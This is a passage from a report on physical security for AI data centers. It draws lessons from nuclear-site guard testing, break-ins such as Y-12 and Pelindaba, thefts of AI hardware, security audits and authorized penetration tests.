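The NRC tests guards at each nuclear plant every three years with force-on-force exercises. Its inspectors walk through the site, study the defenses and work through possible attacks on a model of the facility. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command then help them choose attacks that target possible weaknesses. A mock attack team with simulated weapons and explosives tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor's core or its spent fuel. The plant's regular guards stay on duty while a second group defends against the mock attack.

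In 2025, the NRC ran 33 exercises during 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a nuclear fuel facility. It canceled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding.

| Result in 2025 | Exercises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 30 | The guards carried out their protective strategy successfully |
| Marginal | 1 | The attackers "destroyed" part of a critical set of equipment before the guards stopped them, but not all of it |
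| Ineffective | 2 | The guards failed to show that their strategy worked |

From 2018 through 2025, the number of ineffective exercises ranged from zero to two a year, for a total of eight. The NRC rated the resulting findings as having very low security significance.

These results are good, but the guards know an exercise is coming because the operator has to staff a second force for it. The exercises therefore test the plan and the guards' skills better than their alertness on an ordinary night. They also test only the attack the plant must be able to defeat.

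A marginal result would be worse at a data center than at a reactor. A reactor can lose some safety equipment and stay safe because other equipment does the same job, but a thief succeeds by escaping with one usable copy of the weights.

The NRC plans to stop running the exercises after 2028 and instead observe a single exercise that each operator runs itself. That could encourage operators to look for their own weaknesses, but it also gives them more influence over a test they want to pass.

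### Advance knowledge at Y-12

Y-12, a DOE nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, shows how that influence can go wrong. In June 2003, its guards defeated all four simulated attacks. The site's manager became suspicious because computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two guards who took part in a performance test had viewed the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions. The inspectors concluded that the test results were tainted and unreliable.

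The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating going back to the mid-1980s, such as managers revealing which building and wall the attackers would target. Others said guards had disabled the sensors that register simulated gunshots, or managers had kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and the two employees whom witnesses named denied involvement. An executive at Wackenhut, the guard contractor, said there was "nothing wrong" with what happened in 2003, according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*.

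Wackenhut helped plan the tests that its own guards took, and its fee depended partly on its performance. Each test cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the site couldn't repeat them until it trusted the results. As one remedy, the contractor had begun to record where guards were at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions, which makes it harder to add guards or move them closer.

In August 2012, a month after protesters broke into Y-12, a federal inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard supervisor's patrol car. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that the test and its answers had circulated widely among the guards. Federal inspectors had sent the test to the site's contractors to check its accuracy, partly because federal officials at such sites often lacked the knowledge to check it themselves.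 The guard company later lost its contract to provide more than 500 guards at Y-12, according to Oak Ridge Today.

An AI company that hires contract guards should have someone other than the contractor design and score the guards' tests. That person needs to understand guarding well enough to do this without the contractor's help.

### Sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007, a former Wackenhut manager wrote to the NRC that guards at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping on duty. He blamed excessive overtime and 12-hour shifts. He wrote that guards napped for ten minutes or more between radio checks and that colleagues woke them to answer. He suggested putting cameras in the guard towers and in the room where off-post guards waited.

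The NRC passed a summary of the concerns to Exelon, the plant's owner, but left out the radio checks and the suggestion about the waiting room, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. Exelon found no evidence for the claims, and the NRC closed the case in August. NRC inspectors hadn't looked for sleeping guards during a security inspection that spring.

A guard had been filming his colleagues in that same waiting room, known as the ready room. His video showed ten inattentive guards from one team, on day and night shifts. Guards could read, eat or relax there, but they had to be ready to respond. Supervisors couldn't make surprise checks because the room was locked and a file cabinet blocked the view from outside. The guard had reported the problem in February, and his supervisors told him to be a team player, according to *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation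 of Security Violations*, by the watchdog group POGO.

In a document that the NRC published, Wackenhut said the agency had concluded that the napping guards could still have responded in time, because they weren't required to respond immediately. Even if that is right, colleagues knew about the naps and didn't stop them, and the NRC's usual inspections missed them.

The NRC proposed a $65,000 fine, less than half the yearly cost of one guard by Ghost Robotics' figure. Exelon replaced Wackenhut with its own guards at all ten of its nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*. Losing the work at ten plants was probably a much stronger warning to contractors than the fine. But Wackenhut also guarded the other nine plants, and Exelon's review had found no problems of concern there, so the use of a contractor doesn't by itself explain the violations.

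### Fatigue, incentives and dishonest guards

A contractor paid a fixed price can save money by hiring too few guards and relying on overtime. Tired guards have to stay alert through long shifts in which almost nothing happens. The customer can reduce this risk by specifying the number of guards in the contract, limiting their hours and checking payroll records. Rotating guards between patrols, screens and gates also reduces boredom.

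The NRC (2007) says its inspectors began making random, unannounced visits to guard posts after Peach Bottom, including on nights and weekends. Three Mile Island Alert's *Agency missed sleeping guards* reports that the plant put cameras in the ready room and introduced periodic shift rotations. A data center can copy these measures cheaply. It should also give guards a way to report problems to someone outside the guard company.

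Guards can be insider threats too. They know the patrol schedule, can explain away an alarm and may have keys to rooms they rarely need to enter. An operator can limit the damage a guard could do by not letting guards who monitor alarms open the data halls, and by requiring two people for emergency access.

Some AI companies combine contract guards with their own staff. *Security Specialist*, a job advertisement for xAI's Memphis site, describes an employee who responds to incidents alongside the site's guards and periodically inspects equipment and people in the data halls. *A Defense Contractor Runs Security at xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a post on the anonymous local blog Memphis Security Insider, reports that a defense contractor provides armed guards there, but this is unconfirmed.

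### What the police can do

At most commercial data centers, the police are the only armed response. No published figures appear to exist for how quickly they arrive. Some US cities send officers to a burglar alarm only after someone has confirmed it, so guards there need clear video or a witness before they call.

Police officers who have never visited the site may not know which gate to use or how to get through a mantrap. They may also bring phones and body cameras into rooms that ban them. The operator should agree with police beforehand on a meeting point and an escort, and search any protected room after officers leave it. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* (Goldenberg, 2026) argues that police chiefs and sheriffs should have a role in planning and that the industry should help them prepare.

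Federal involvement is growing but still limited. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that the FBI had increased its contact with data center operators, and experts told a House subcommittee that the government should do more. At that time, the Trump administration hadn't indicated that it wanted new security requirements for data centers. In November, Rajic (2026) urged policymakers to consider the physical protection of data centers in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*.

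Police involvement can also affect people who pose no threat. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a police document showing that officers search social media for posts opposing AI data centers. A civil rights lawyer quoted by ArcaMax called the document an effort to demonize community opposition. Such monitoring might reveal a planned blockade but probably not a foreign intelligence operation.

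### Whether AI sites should have armed guards

The best argument for armed guards is that the police may arrive too late. If intruders need nine minutes and the police need 20, only people already on the site can stop them. Unarmed guards can't safely confront an armed team, and in the Chicago robbery that RAND cites, the robbers overpowered the guard. Visible weapons may also deter criminals.

Opponents can point out that such attacks are rare. Mission Critical counts five reported incidents of physical sabotage or equipment theft at data centers from 2006 to 2016. The true number is probably higher, since the Chicago data center alone had four break-ins in two years, but even several times as many would be few. Armed guards also do little to stop a technician from secretly copying the weights.

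Protests make the decision harder. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. Someone also shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center. The threats and the shooting show that some opponents are dangerous, but most people protesting at a gate are not, and a guard who shot one of them could kill someone who posed no threat.

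Armed guards therefore make most sense at the few sites that hold the most valuable model weights, where the operator expects armed attackers and the police can't arrive in time. Those sites can keep the armed team near the data halls and have unarmed guards deal with visitors and protesters at the fence. Elsewhere, stronger doors and earlier detection are usually a better use of the money, because they give the police more time to arrive without adding guns to the site.

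### When soldiers come

No private guard force can stop an army. RAND's example of a military takeover is Myanmar's 2021 coup, in which soldiers entered data centers. Ten guards with rifles might have briefly delayed those soldiers, but would probably have been killed. Calling the police would have been useless because the soldiers were seizing control of the state.

Guards can't do much about an attack from the air. A former federal prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that data centers have few ways to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. Only governments have air defenses, and they decide which sites to cover.

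A company can still limit what soldiers would gain. It can avoid putting its most valuable weights in countries where a coup or invasion is plausible, keep the encryption keys for stored copies elsewhere, and prepare to shut down and wipe machines remotely. Guards should have written orders not to fight a military force. Their job would be to raise the alarm early enough for someone outside the country to cut off access to the keys, and then to get the staff out.

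## How intruders got into nuclear sites and data centers

Most well-documented break-ins at guarded sites involved a few people with simple tools. Companies rarely publish their security failures, so the most detailed accounts come from nuclear plants, where official inquiries recorded what the guards and sensors did.

### The Y-12 break-in

Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, keeps highly enriched uranium in a fortified storage building. The plant planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the United States. Early on July 28 that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences around the storage building and defaced its outer wall.

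The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what the guards did, though without clock times:

1. Alarms went off as the activists came through the fences. The guards knew immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.
2. A guard inside the building, right beside the place where the activists were coming in, checked the area with a movable camera. Two of them had already crawled through the outermost fence and were cutting the next one. They appeared on the guard's screen, but he didn't notice them.
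3. At about the same time, another guard silenced a local alarm without looking outside.
4. The activists cut the last fence and beat on the building with a hammer. Guards assumed they were maintenance workers.
5. An officer drove up and stayed in his vehicle to answer a supervisor's phone call. He noticed the activists only when they walked over to surrender. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them take things out of their backpacks.
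6. A supervisor arrived and took control. A lieutenant then locked down the area, and tactical teams and armored vehicles searched for other intruders.

The sensors detected the intruders, but the guards misjudged the alarms. Two months before the break-in, a federal review had found that Y-12's systems were very likely to detect intruders. The inspectors didn't dispute this finding, but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarm system.

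Frequent false alarms may have made the guards complacent, according to a senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the plant. The guards who heard the hammering also said that maintenance workers often turned up at night without warning. Plant officials said they had an approval process for such work that included the guard contractor. The inspectors couldn't reconcile the two accounts. A data center has the same problem if its guards don't know which repairs to expect on their shift.

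### Broken cameras and split responsibilities at Y-12

A fixed camera that covered the place where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. The guard used a movable camera instead, although NNSA rules allowed this only if staff had locked it in position. An intruder can watch which way a movable camera is pointing and stay out of its view.

Another security feature, which the inspectors didn't name, was broken. It would probably have exposed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because staff tested only whether the device was sending a signal, not whether all its functions worked.

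Y-12 didn't rate its cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait. Pantex, a similar plant in Texas, did rate them as critical, and the Department of Energy required staff to start repairing such equipment within 24 hours. A manager at Y-12 said critical repairs there took 5 to 10 days, then acknowledged that this was only a goal. The repair crews were also installing an $85 million security upgrade without any extra staff, which added to the backlog of broken equipment.

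When a camera was broken, the plant relied on sending a guard to look, which failed on July 28 because nobody went promptly. Guards often learned that equipment was broken only when they tried to use it. Managers received a daily list of faults but never worked out whether several of them together left one area exposed. A data center operator could sort its list of faults by zone and post a guard wherever two layers of security are down at once.

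One contractor ran the cameras and alarms, and another supplied the guards. Federal officials believed they couldn't make the plant's contractor repair equipment as long as a stopgap was in place. AI companies that rent a campus could easily end up with a similar split, where the landlord owns the equipment and a separate company employs the guards, so the contract should name one person who can order a repair.

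Budget pressure also contributed. NNSA had dropped an extra barrier around the storage building before construction ended in 2008. One official told the inspectors that the building was strong enough without it, while others blamed the budget. After NNSA told the site in late 2011 to plan for less security funding, the guard contractor ended nightly patrols inside the area and reduced its roving patrols.

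Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in. It repaired the broken equipment, though one camera failed again within days. The site also began adding barriers and reducing false alarms. NNSA put the guards under the contractor that ran the plant, and the guard contractor canceled a plan to cut 70 jobs.

Inspectors recommended in 2004 that the Department of Energy integrate its security and access control systems, according to the department's Office of Inspector General (2015). POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes the 2015 audit's finding that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades and still hadn't integrated them. Project managers and outside experts thought the system needed extensive reengineering.

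A jury convicted the three activists of sabotage. They spent about two years in prison before an appeals court overturned those convictions in 2015, because prosecutors hadn't proved that the activists meant to harm national defense.

### The attack on Pelindaba

Pelindaba, a nuclear research center near Pretoria, South Africa, stores weapons-grade uranium from the bombs the country dismantled in the 1990s. Shortly after midnight on November 8, 2007, two armed groups broke in at different places. Information about the break-ins comes mainly from journalists and from Necsa, the state company that runs the site, and their accounts conflict on some points.

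Four men approached through a ravine that guards on the perimeter road couldn't see into. One of them took about 20 minutes to get under the electrified wires, according to CBS News' *Nuke Facility Raid An Inside Job?*. He then disabled an alarm, cut a communications cable and shut off power to part of the fence. A camera recorded the intruders, but the staff assigned to watch the monitors didn't report them.

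The men walked three-quarters of a mile to the fire station, took a ladder from a fire engine and climbed into the emergency control center, where staff monitored alarms. Anton Gerber, who worked there, phoned the security office for help. The men beat him and shot him in the chest, and one of them held a gun to his colleague's head. The men then fled, and Gerber survived.

Gerber said security should have arrived in about three minutes. CBS saw a phone log indicating that it took 24. Necsa's chief executive said it took less time than that but didn't say how long.

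A faster response to Gerber's call might have caught the men, but someone watching the camera could have stopped them much earlier. The crawl under the fence and the three-quarter-mile walk, which takes about 15 minutes, together took about 35 minutes. If a camera operator had raised the alarm at the start, even guards who needed 24 minutes could have reached the control center before the intruders.

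Gerber was off duty and there by chance, keeping his fiancée company while she filled in for a colleague. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba*, he spotted the intruders because of a barking dog. If the intruders had quietly captured the control center, they might have stopped its staff from passing on further alarms. That risk is a good reason for a second alarm station, which Bowen and colleagues recommend in their guide for the NRC.

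The other group exchanged gunfire with a patrol and fled, according to Sowetan's *No threat to reactor* (2008). Necsa told CBS it didn't think the two groups were connected.

Nobody has established what the attackers wanted. South African officials described an attempted burglary. But an unpublished report by a private investigator concluded that the men had inside help and special training, and were probably after the uranium, according to people familiar with the report who spoke to the Center for Public Integrity. Leaked South African intelligence documents blamed China, according to Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables*. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in* reports that experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat.

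The sources disagree on what was stolen. World Nuclear News says the men took a computer, while the Center for Public Integrity says they left with only a cell phone. A South African ambassador told CBS that they tried to take a notebook computer but left it behind.

The attackers clearly knew a lot about the site's defenses, so inside help is plausible, but they could have gotten the information in other ways. A journalist told a French parliamentary inquiry that parts of the access plans for Belgium's nuclear plants had ended up with a subcontractor in India. Operators should therefore restrict who can see alarm diagrams, including at the companies that install the alarms.

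Necsa suspended a group of security staff, including their manager, and the two camera operators lost their jobs. A security upgrade had been underway since 2006, and the international experts considered it an appropriate basis for protecting the site. More than seven years after the attack, nobody had been charged.

### Protesters at Cattenom and Brize Norton

On October 12, 2017, eight Greenpeace activists entered the Cattenom nuclear plant in northeastern France and set off fireworks. Greenpeace wanted stronger buildings around the pools that hold spent fuel. EDF, which operates the plant, said security had detained the activists within eight minutes, according to the German broadcaster DW. EDF considered this proof that its security worked.

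An eight-minute response was too slow to stop the fireworks, and it might also be too slow to stop someone from damaging a data center's outdoor transformers or cooling units. It might be fast enough to catch a thief who still has to get back to the fence.

A court sentenced two people to prison for the Cattenom break-in and gave several others suspended sentences. An appeals court overturned the prison sentences in January 2020, according to Chronicle.lu's *Metz Court of Appeal Overturns Greenpeace Activists' Prison Sentence for Cattenom Break-in* (2020).

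Greenpeace tried to enter French nuclear sites 14 times in 30 years, according to the French National Assembly's inquiry report, *La sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires* (2018). Some people told the inquiry that the activists got in only because Greenpeace phoned ahead and the operators chose not to send many guards. But several defense and security officials said the activists called only once they were on site. If the officials are right, the entries are fair evidence of weak defenses.

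France's interior ministry warned that protests could slow guards' decisions during a real attack, especially if terrorists pretended to be protesters. Guards at a data center would face the same uncertainty. They can respond quickly to everyone who crosses the fence without treating them all as terrorists, for example by locking the data halls while an officer identifies them.

Yannick Rousselet of Greenpeace France testified under oath that France had created special police platoons for its nuclear sites after Greenpeace got into some of them in 2007 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Yannick Rousselet, responsable nucléaire de Greenpeace France*, 2018). He estimated that only four or five of the about 1,000 officers in the 20 platoons were present at each site at any time.

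That estimate looks low. Each platoon has 50 officers, and staffing one post around the clock takes about five, so a site could have ten on duty at a time. It would have fewer if some officers worked only day shifts or were helping elsewhere, which Rousselet said sometimes happened. He also argued that harsher penalties might keep out peaceful activists but wouldn't stop a serious attacker.

On June 20, 2025, two members of the group Palestine Action rode electric scooters into RAF Brize Norton, the British air force's largest base. They sprayed paint into the engines of two refueling aircraft and left before anyone caught them. Police estimated the damage at about £7 million. The government ordered a review of security at military bases and banned the group under terrorism law. It was unclear from early public accounts which alarms sounded, if any.

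Open ground delays an intruder on a scooter much less than one on foot. Crossing a kilometer takes about 12 minutes at walking pace but less than two and a half at 25 kilometers per hour. An operator that calculates delay times for people on foot should also calculate them for scooters and bicycles, which can fit through gaps that would stop a car.

### The Chicago robberies

RAND's example of an armed break-in took place in October 2007 at a Chicago data center run by the web hosting company C I Host. The Register reported at the time that at least two masked intruders cut through a reinforced wall with a power saw. They repeatedly used a stun gun on the night manager, hit the manager with a blunt object and took at least 20 servers.

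The robbers avoided any checks at the doors by cutting through the wall. The assault also shows the danger of relying on one person at night. A colleague watching from another building could have called the police when the manager stopped responding. The manager could also have carried an alarm that goes off after a fall or a missed check-in.

The robbers may have wanted only the hardware, but they also got the customers' data. Thieves who robbed an AI data center could likewise take model weights without knowing it. Encrypting the drives and keeping the keys elsewhere protects the weights even if the guards fail to stop a robbery.

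After three earlier break-ins in about two years, the owner had strong reasons to expect another. Tenants of a shared building should ask the landlord about past break-ins and what they changed after each one.

### Stolen AI equipment

*Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, October 2026) summarized an NBC News investigation in which industry leaders and investigators put losses since June at more than $100 million. That figure covers equipment stolen in transit, so it isn't evidence that anyone broke into a data center.

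The $100 million is an estimate, and it's hard to reconcile with other counts. Overhaul, the risk management firm, had recorded just over $150 million in AI cargo losses since it began tracking them. If that total includes the $100 million, about two-thirds of the recorded losses occurred in a few months. That could be true, but the two counts may use different definitions.

The trend is better supported than the total. Overhaul found that AI-related thefts had risen 34% since 2024 and their total value more than 110%, according to Rogelberg, so the average theft was worth at least 57% more. TechSpot reports a similar pattern for all cargo. CargoNet, which tracks cargo theft, counted 26% fewer incidents than a year earlier, but the value of the stolen goods more than doubled.

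| Where the thieves struck | Reported cases |
|---|---|
| Warehouses and yards | More than $7 million in Nvidia chips from a California warehouse in December 2024, a day before delivery; two trailers of sand from a self-driving truck company in September 2026 |
| Trucks | $13 million in equipment on its way to a campus in Georgia; a $10 million server rack on its way to Texas; $11.4 million in Nvidia hardware collected in Oakland and never delivered |
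| Construction sites | None of the individual cases in these reports, though much of the stolen equipment was on its way to one |
| Operating data centers | None of the individual cases in these reports |

In both the Georgia and Texas cases, someone rammed the vehicle escorting the truck. The Georgia trailer later turned up empty in a parking lot. In the Texas case, someone had also manipulated the escort's or shipment's GPS tracker. A second, hidden tracker would make this harder, and the company should treat a lost signal as an alarm.

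The Oakland thieves apparently didn't need force. *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware* (Bild, 2026) reports that the truck that collected the shipment had the logo the warehouse expected, and that investigators lost track of it in Southern California. Investigators haven't disclosed how the thieves got control of the cargo. If the truck didn't belong to the trucking company, the warehouse might have found out by calling the company to check the driver's and truck's details.

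Police recovered the stolen trailers of sand the same day, after a friend of an executive happened to see them parked outside an office. One trailer had an Nvidia logo on it, which may have attracted the thieves, so plain trailers would probably have been safer.

New servers don't contain model weights, so these thefts cause financial losses and delays but don't expose a model. The risk is greater when a company moves weights between sites on encrypted drives, as the SL5 draft allows for large transfers. An escort that works against ordinary thieves may not be enough for such a shipment. Stolen equipment that police recover is also a risk, because someone may have altered it. The buyer should either inspect it thoroughly before installing it or not install it.

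There appears to be no public inquiry into a break-in at an operating AI or cloud data center in 2025 or 2026 that is nearly as detailed as the one at Y-12. The American Security Project describes physical attacks from that period, such as homemade explosives and drone strikes, but these hit equipment or buildings from outside.

### Comparing the failures

In the table, "unknown" means that the public accounts don't settle the matter.

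| Case | Detection | Assessment | Delay | Response | Insider help | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, 2012 | Alarms sounded | Guards dismissed or misread them | Three fences; planned barrier never built | Late and careless | None reported | Camera broken for about six months |
| Pelindaba, 2007 | Camera recorded the men; they disabled some alarms | Camera operators didn't report them | About 20 minutes at the fence | 24 minutes by a phone log; the operator disputes it | Suspected, never proved | Unknown |
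| Cattenom, 2017 | Unknown how, but fast enough for an arrest | Unknown | Too little to prevent the fireworks | Arrest within eight minutes, according to EDF | None reported | Unknown |
| Brize Norton, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Too little to protect the aircraft | Too late to catch anyone at the base | None reported | Unknown |
| Chicago, 2007 | Unknown | Unknown | Robbers sawed through the wall | They overpowered the night manager | Unknown | Unknown |
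| Truck thefts, 2026 | Someone manipulated a GPS tracker in one case | Oakland truck looked genuine | Little once the thieves had the truck | Thieves rammed the escorts in two cases | Unknown | Unknown |

At both Y-12 and Pelindaba, a camera showed the intruders while there was still time to stop them, but the people watching missed them. At a site with a similar weakness, software that flags people on screen, or a rule that a guard must go and look, would probably help more than another camera.

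Insider help is the hardest failure for outsiders to judge. Workers can also do damage without any break-in, as in the Doel 4 sabotage. At Flamanville, a French nuclear site, someone stole 150 padlocks in May 2018 from cabinets that held computer equipment for control systems, but left the equipment intact. The French inquiry took the theft as a sign that potentially malicious workers were present and able to act. If locks were stolen from a data center's racks, staff should replace them and search for added devices, even if nothing else was missing.

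### Why the public record is incomplete

These cases overrepresent break-ins that are easy to notice. Protesters want people to know what they did, and the Y-12 activists surrendered to the first officer who arrived. When thieves take a truck or a rack of servers, the loss is obvious. A spy who copies a file or plants a small device tries to leave no sign, so the most successful intrusions are the least likely to become public.

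Spies could break into many data centers without the public finding out. If they entered ten, and each entry had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that none did.

Break-ins by protesters are also imperfect evidence of what spies could do. Protesters usually have less money and training, so a site that can't stop them probably can't stop a well-prepared spy at the same fence. But they may accept arrest, which lets them take risks that a spy would avoid. The Y-12 activists never got inside the storage building, so their break-in reveals little about whether its walls and inner guards would have stopped someone who wanted the uranium.

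There is no publicly confirmed case of someone breaking into a building and stealing a leading AI model's weights. The equipment thefts reported since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* involved hardware in transit. This is weak evidence that AI data centers are secure, because someone who stole weights could run the model in private for years, while chip thieves have to find buyers, which can give them away.

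## Testing and auditing the controls

A good spy would leave no sign of a break-in, so someone has to check whether each control exists, whether people follow it, and whether it would stop a capable intruder. An inspector can see that a data hall has a mantrap, and records of how often guards open the door beside it show whether people use it properly. Two testers have to try going through the mantrap together to find out whether it would stop them.

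### What auditors sample

In a SOC 2 audit, the operator describes its controls and an accounting firm examines them. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a single date. A Type 2 report is more useful because it covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or 12 months. The auditors interview staff, watch procedures, inspect equipment and check a sample of records, such as the approvals for new badges.

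Microsoft lists eight data center controls in the SOC 2 report on its Azure cloud. They include granting and reviewing access, surveillance, incident response and maintaining critical equipment. An auditor can check most of these by reading records and walking through the building. Judging by their names, none involves testing whether an intruder could get in.

Sampling shows whether a procedure usually works, but an intruder may need only one exception. Suppose 500 people lose their right to enter a site in a year, and the operator forgets to cancel ten of their badges. An auditor who checks 25 of the 500 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

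A SOC 2 report can also exclude a supplier's controls, so an AI company's report might not cover its landlord's fence and guards. Auditors can give a favorable overall opinion while listing failures of individual controls. Customers should therefore read the scope and the test results as well as the opinion.

To get an ISO 27001 certificate, a company states which of the standard's controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. If a company has many similar sites, auditors may visit only some of them, often about the square root of the total. A company with 100 data centers could be certified after auditors visit ten, so a customer should ask whether they visited the building that holds its machines.

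These audits are good evidence that a control exists and reasonable evidence that staff follow it. They are much weaker evidence that the control would stop a capable intruder, because an operator can pass by consistently following a procedure that a spy could get around.

### Accreditation and government inspection

SCIF accreditation is more demanding. A government official reviews the security plan before construction and has the finished room inspected before anyone uses it for classified work. After that, officials inspect the room at least every five years, and the site's own staff inspect it every year. The government can withdraw its approval if the room no longer meets the rules.

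The inspectors compare the room with fixed requirements for its walls, locks and alarms, so they can reject a room that is too weak even if its staff follow every procedure. Meeting the requirements is only indirect evidence that the room would keep out an intruder, since the inspectors don't normally try to break in. Mock attacks at nuclear plants come closer to testing whether the defenses would stop an intruder.

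Outside inspectors can also discover that a control hasn't been fully implemented. Auditors found that two of the measures the NSA adopted after the Snowden leaks were incomplete, though the agency had reported them as complete. But inspectors can miss problems in areas they don't examine, as in the federal review before the Y-12 break-in, which covered only the alarm system.

The SL5 draft allows a company to accredit its own site, which is less independent than a government inspection. The company could make up some of the difference by hiring outside inspectors who report to the board rather than to the managers who want to open the site.

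### How an authorized break-in test works

*A Message of Support* (Kennedy, 2019) describes a physical penetration test as an authorized attempt to find weaknesses in a building's security by getting in. The operator first decides what the testers should try to reach. At a data center, the goal could be to photograph a numbered card staff have left inside a data hall. The photograph proves that the testers reached the hall, and they don't have to touch a machine that is running a model.

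Written rules set the dates, buildings and permitted methods for a test. They should specify whether testers may pick locks, force doors, pose as contractors or enter at night. They should also ban anything that could hurt people or shut down the site, such as setting off a fire alarm or opening electrical equipment.

Testers carry a signed letter of authority with the phone numbers of at least two people who can confirm it at any hour. Whoever checks the letter should call a number the site already has on file, because a real intruder could carry a forged letter listing an accomplice's number. Only a few managers should know about the test in advance, because guards who hear about it may be unusually alert.

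An armed guard who believes an attack is real may shoot, so the operator shouldn't send unannounced testers against an armed post. It can instead test armed guards in announced exercises and use surprise tests for reception desks, loading docks and ordinary doors. Testers should stop and identify themselves as soon as a guard confronts them.

The testers' report should give the time of each step, including when each sensor went off, when a guard looked at the alarm and when someone arrived. The operator can use these times to correct its calculation of whether guards would arrive in time. The operator should give each weakness a repair deadline and a named person responsible for the repair. The testers should return afterward to check that the repair works.

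A successful entry proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the site is secure. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at a 95% confidence level. Testers also can't blackmail a technician or spend two years getting hired, as a spy could. The operator can partly make up for this by giving testers a working badge and having them start inside the building, which tests whether the inner layers would stop an insider.

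RAND asks for more skilled testers as the threat grows, from physical penetration tests at SL3 to red teams, groups that imitate an attacker, at SL4. The SL4 teams should have experience of how intelligence services work, which makes them more likely to try patient or unusual approaches. Even they couldn't reproduce the years-long state operation that the SL5 draft is meant to address, so withstanding a red team for a month is a useful test but doesn't show that a site meets SL5.

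### The arrest of two testers in Iowa

In September 2019, police arrested Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn during a nighttime security test at the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. The Iowa Judicial Branch had hired their employer, the security firm Coalfire. The rules of the test allowed lockpicking if it caused no significant damage, according to a summary of an Ars Technica article. The men spent about 20 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail.

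The security testers arrested for assessing courthouse security in Iowa were initially charged with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, according to Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared Of All Criminal Charges* (2020). Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespassing. The county attorney dismissed those charges in January 2020, according to Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020). The testers sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and more than six years after their arrest, they will receive $600,000 in a settlement, according to Goodin's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* (2026).

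The client and the testers disagreed about what the contract allowed. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the contract authorized physical testing at five locations. The Judicial Branch said it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. The testers believe the settlement confirms that their work was authorized, but it isn't a court ruling on what the contract meant.

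They also disagreed with the sheriff about who could give permission. He maintained that the state had no authority to approve a break-in at the courthouse because it belonged to the county. Catching the two men was arguably a success for the courthouse's security, but the state and the county had made a mistake by not settling the question beforehand.

An AI company could easily repeat this mistake in a rented building. Permission from the tenant may not cover the landlord's fence, another customer's cage or a hyperscaler's loading dock. Everyone who controls part of the testers' route should sign the letter of authority. During the test, the operator also needs a way to reach a senior police officer who can confirm that it is genuine. The tenant should find out before signing the lease whether the landlord will allow any test.

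### Measures worth tracking

Audits and break-in tests happen only occasionally, so the operator also needs figures that show problems as they develop.

| Measure | What a bad value indicates | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an alarm until guards are in position | Too few guards, distant posts or slow judgment of alarms | An average hides the slowest responses |
| Doors held open, per 1,000 entries | An entrance that is too slow, a faulty door or staff letting others in | It also falls when a door sensor breaks |
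| Unexplained badge events, such as an exit without an entry | Tailgating, shared badges or a copied badge | Staff may close cases without finding the cause |
| Time to cancel access after someone leaves | Late notice from managers or subcontractors, or door controllers with old lists | The clock may start when the request arrives, not when the person leaves |
| Share of test items that searches miss | Poor technique, unsuitable equipment or tired guards | Testers may use items that are too easy to find, or guards may know about the test |
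| Security repairs past their deadline | Too few technicians, missing parts or a dispute over who pays | One camera at a weak point may matter more than 20 minor faults |

Suppose guards take three minutes to respond to each of nine alarms and 20 minutes to respond to a tenth. The average response time is 4.7 minutes, which would meet a five-minute limit even though one response took four times the limit. The operator should therefore track the slowest responses and find out what caused them.

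Very good figures can also indicate a problem. If a busy entrance records no doors held open for a month, the sensor may be broken. Managers whose bonuses depend on the figures have a reason to hide bad ones, so someone outside the security team should occasionally check the figures against video and raw door records. Figures are harder to compare between companies because each may define an alarm or a late repair differently.

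### Publishing results without helping attackers

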